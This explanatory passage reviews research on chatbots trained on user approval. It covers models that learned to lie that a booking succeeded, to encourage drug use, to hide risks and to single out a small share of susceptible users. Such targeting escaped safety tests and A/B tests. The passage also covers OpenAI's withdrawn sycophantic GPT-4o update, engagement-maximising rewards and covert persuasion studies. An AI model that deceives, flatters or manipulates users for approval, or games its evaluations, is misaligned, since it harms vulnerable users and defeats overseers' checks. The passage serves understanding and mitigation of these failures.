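A chatbot doesn't need to plan far ahead to exploit people, because flattery or a lie can earn approval immediately. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings. It had already had safety training. Language models played the users and supplied the ratings. Conversations lasted one or two turns and covered four situations:

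- **Therapy:** the user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and approves of encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the booking tool fails, but the user can't see this. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it.
- **Advice:** the user is unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
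- **Politics:** the user asks a question that reveals their views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

In these runs, every user's feedback could reward harmful behaviour. The team then repeated the therapy training with a mix of users, only some of whom were susceptible, meaning that their background information implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the susceptible users' background information didn't describe them as gullible. No other policy would earn as much reward, because both kinds of user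 approve of the responses they get.

The simulated users rated harmful replies favourably because the researchers had instructed the models to do so. Williams and colleagues argue only that a minority of real people might give such feedback. Real users also don't come with a written description of their character, although a chatbot may be able to infer their traits from what they write.

### Which safeguards worked, and which backfired?

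Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. They did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so it looked safer than it was.

The team then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot learned from the remaining borderline ones and still gave clearly harmful replies.

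Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same on them as before training. Its written reasoning was also an unreliable warning, because it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four situations and trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and they measured how much more harmful each model's replies were to these users than to the rest. Larger models exploited users less in the therapy conversations (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the advice and politics conversations (0.81 and 0.72).

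Eshuijs and colleagues trace this reversal to features of the situations, such as whether the model acts as a therapist and whether it has to infer a user's susceptibility from their writing. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger model will be safer. Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would exploit users. A sycophancy test did for the advice conversations, where models that scored as less sycophantic before training exploited users less.

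The training method also matters. In each round, Williams and colleagues trained on the 10 highest-rated and 10 lowest-rated of 160 conversations, so a single unusual harmful reply could influence the chatbot if it was rated highly. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO with five replies per message, which mainly reinforces behaviour the model already shows fairly often. A model with good safety training seldom writes harmful replies, so GRPO is less likely to reinforce them.

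*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) changes the reward. The model answers the same true-or-false question several times while a user pushes for one answer. With each answer, it predicts what share of the answers will be "true". The reward favours answers that are more common than predicted. If 60% of the answers are "true" and every prediction was 50%, "true" scores log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and "false" scores log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. A second part of the reward favours accurate predictions.

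This training reduced the share of answers the model changed under pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. It needs neither correct answers nor user ratings. But the results are for factual questions, and they don't show that the method would stop a chatbot from encouraging someone to take drugs.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case with real users. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

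The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so the ratings probably contributed, but this has not been proven.

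Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- **Offline tests** generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests** with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** had tried the model by hand, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests track ratings, preferences between replies and usage. A model trained to win approval would likely do well on these measures, so the tests were poorly suited to revealing the problem.

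OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

Users may not notice sycophancy even when it harms them. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 students improve faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that agreed with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, relied more on bad advice and did significantly worse. But they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. The study was small, and its chatbots were designed to differ sharply. Still, training a system on these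 students' ratings would not have favoured the chatbot that helped them more.

### How an average hides harm to a few

Suppose the old and new versions of a chatbot give 98% of users the same good replies, and these users approve of half of those replies. The new version encourages the other 2% in harmful plans, which raises their approval rate from 50% to 90%. The overall approval rate rises from 50% to 50.8%, so an A/B test would record the harm as a small improvement.

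Reading a random sample of conversations might not reveal it either. If the susceptible users get harmful advice 80% of the time, 1.6% of all conversations are harmful. A reviewer who reads 50 of them has a 45% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

The 2% comes from the experiment by Williams and colleagues and is not an estimate of how many real people are susceptible. But a small share of a large service's users is still a lot of people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the withdrawn update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 2% would be 10 million.

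Developers could test for targeting by sending a chatbot pairs of messages that make the same request, one with signs that the user is vulnerable and one without. Worse advice for the vulnerable user would be a problem whatever the chatbot's average score. Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of messages used in training, since general tests may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. To find harm that users don't notice, developers would have to measure something other than immediate approval, such as whether users still think the advice was good a week later.

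*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes tests on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The tests separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. This matters because a model can use such tactics often without success, or rarely but with serious effects.

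### Rewards that keep people talking

A system can also exploit people by keeping them in a conversation. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classifies chatbot replies that steer users towards prolonged or repeated use as manipulative.

Peng and colleagues base their reward on how likely the simulated user is to leave, without distinguishing users who leave bored from those who leave satisfied. Suppose a pupil asks how to add two fractions. A complete explanation answers the question, so the pupil has a 60% chance of leaving and the reward is 0. If the chatbot explains only the first step, the chance of leaving is 10% and the reward is 0.8. Peng and colleagues also use conversation length as one measure of success, alongside coherence and satisfaction.

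Rewarding the system for solving the problem, minus a small penalty for each turn, removes this incentive. With the reward used for the restaurant and laptop recommender described earlier, a suitable recommendation earns 17 after three turns and 10 after ten. But a penalty per turn can discourage useful questions, and it would be a poor fit for someone who wants to talk about a bereavement. The system also needs a reliable way to check whether it has solved the problem. Otherwise, it may learn to claim success early, as in the booking conversations.

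Developers could instead leave length out of the reward and monitor it separately. But other rewards can still affect length, as they did when Meta's chatbot said needless goodbyes.

### How strong is gradual influence?

AI systems can be very persuasive in a conversation about a particular issue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But in everyday use, a chatbot would have to influence people while they are asking about other things.

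Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people who used a specially built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that followed secret instructions for eight weeks to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used the normal version throughout, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

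The secret arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a specific basic-income proposal. The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards.

The effect was weak partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to secret persuasion never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to encourage economic topics. But lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect on people who did see the arguments was still only 0.068. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over time, and people whose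 earlier conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) gives more cause for concern. It reports that manipulative replies still affected people's behaviour a week later, and that people recovered less after repeated exposure. These replies used tactics such as appeals to authority and emotion, whereas Velez and colleagues' chatbot mentioned the policy only briefly. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This absence is weaker evidence than an experiment, since gradual influence would be hard to notice.

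The chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues also differs from the cases earlier in this section because it followed a fixed instruction and did not learn from people's responses. A system that did learn might discover whom to target, when, and with what wording. However, training on approval would probably discourage it from arguing against users' opinions. Participants who received the secret arguments were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A system trained on approval is more likely to reinforce what people already believe or want to do, and the experiment did not test how strongly such reinforcement affects them.

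The small average could also reflect large effects on a few people. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 2% of people moved by 1.7 standard deviations and nobody else moved. About 1,150 people in the secret-persuasion group completed the final survey, so 2% would be only 23 people. The researchers compared groups such as heavy users and those who trusted the chatbot, but most of the differences were too uncertain to interpret, and an effect on only 23 people would be even harder to detect.
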